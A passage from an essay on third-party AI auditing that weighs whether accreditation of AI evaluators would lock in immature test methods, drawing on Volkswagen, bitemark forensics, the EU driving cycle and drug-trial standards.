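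Neither level is designed to catch a developer determined to cheat. Volkswagen would probably have passed both, because its cars did well in the standard test and it left the software out of its paperwork. Brundage and colleagues borrow the distinction between error and fraud from financial auditing, where the public often believes a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI company could benefit from the same misunderstanding by announcing that it had "passed an independent audit" without stating the level.

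### Would accreditation freeze immature methods?

Several bodies could soon decide who counts as a qualified evaluator. California has passed two laws on AI auditors this year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One has a state agency convene working groups to set standards, and the other creates a register and bans unregistered people from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

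The case for delaying accreditation is that nobody yet knows which methods deserve approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's overview *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Accreditation could make weak tests look reliable. Bitemark examiners had their own certification board from 1976, and 40 years later PCAST found that the method had no foundational validity.

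An official test can also become obsolete while still in use. Until 2017 the EU measured cars' fuel use with a laboratory driving cycle last revised in the 1990s. Manufacturers learned to do well on it. By one estimate, new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9 per cent in 2001 and about 42 per cent in 2015. AI benchmarks become outdated much faster than the driving cycle did.

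An accreditor can assess how a laboratory works without prescribing its tests. The American requirement for adequate and well-controlled drug trials has lasted more than 60 years because it doesn't name a particular test. ISO/IEC 17025 already lets assessors approve a laboratory's ability to develop and validate new methods within a field. An accreditor could let a laboratory that tests AI models for hacking ability change its benchmarks, but require it to keep every transcript, validate each new set of tasks before using it, and score a disguised reference model correctly twice a year.

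Waiting is also risky, because companies are hiring auditors now and whatever those first contracts allow could become normal practice. I expect a company used to choosing its own auditor to resist having one assigned by lottery later.

The reply is convincing about records, conflicts of interest and proficiency tests, but it doesn't solve the problem found in MIX13, where accredited laboratories disagreed enormously because they used different methods. An accreditor should therefore state on the certificate that it has assessed the laboratory's competence, but not whether a score on the laboratory's tests shows that a model is dangerous. California should also be careful not to define an audit too broadly in its ban on unregistered auditors. Small research groups invent many of the new methods, and under a broad definition they could need a licence just to publish a test showing that an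 accredited laboratory had missed something.
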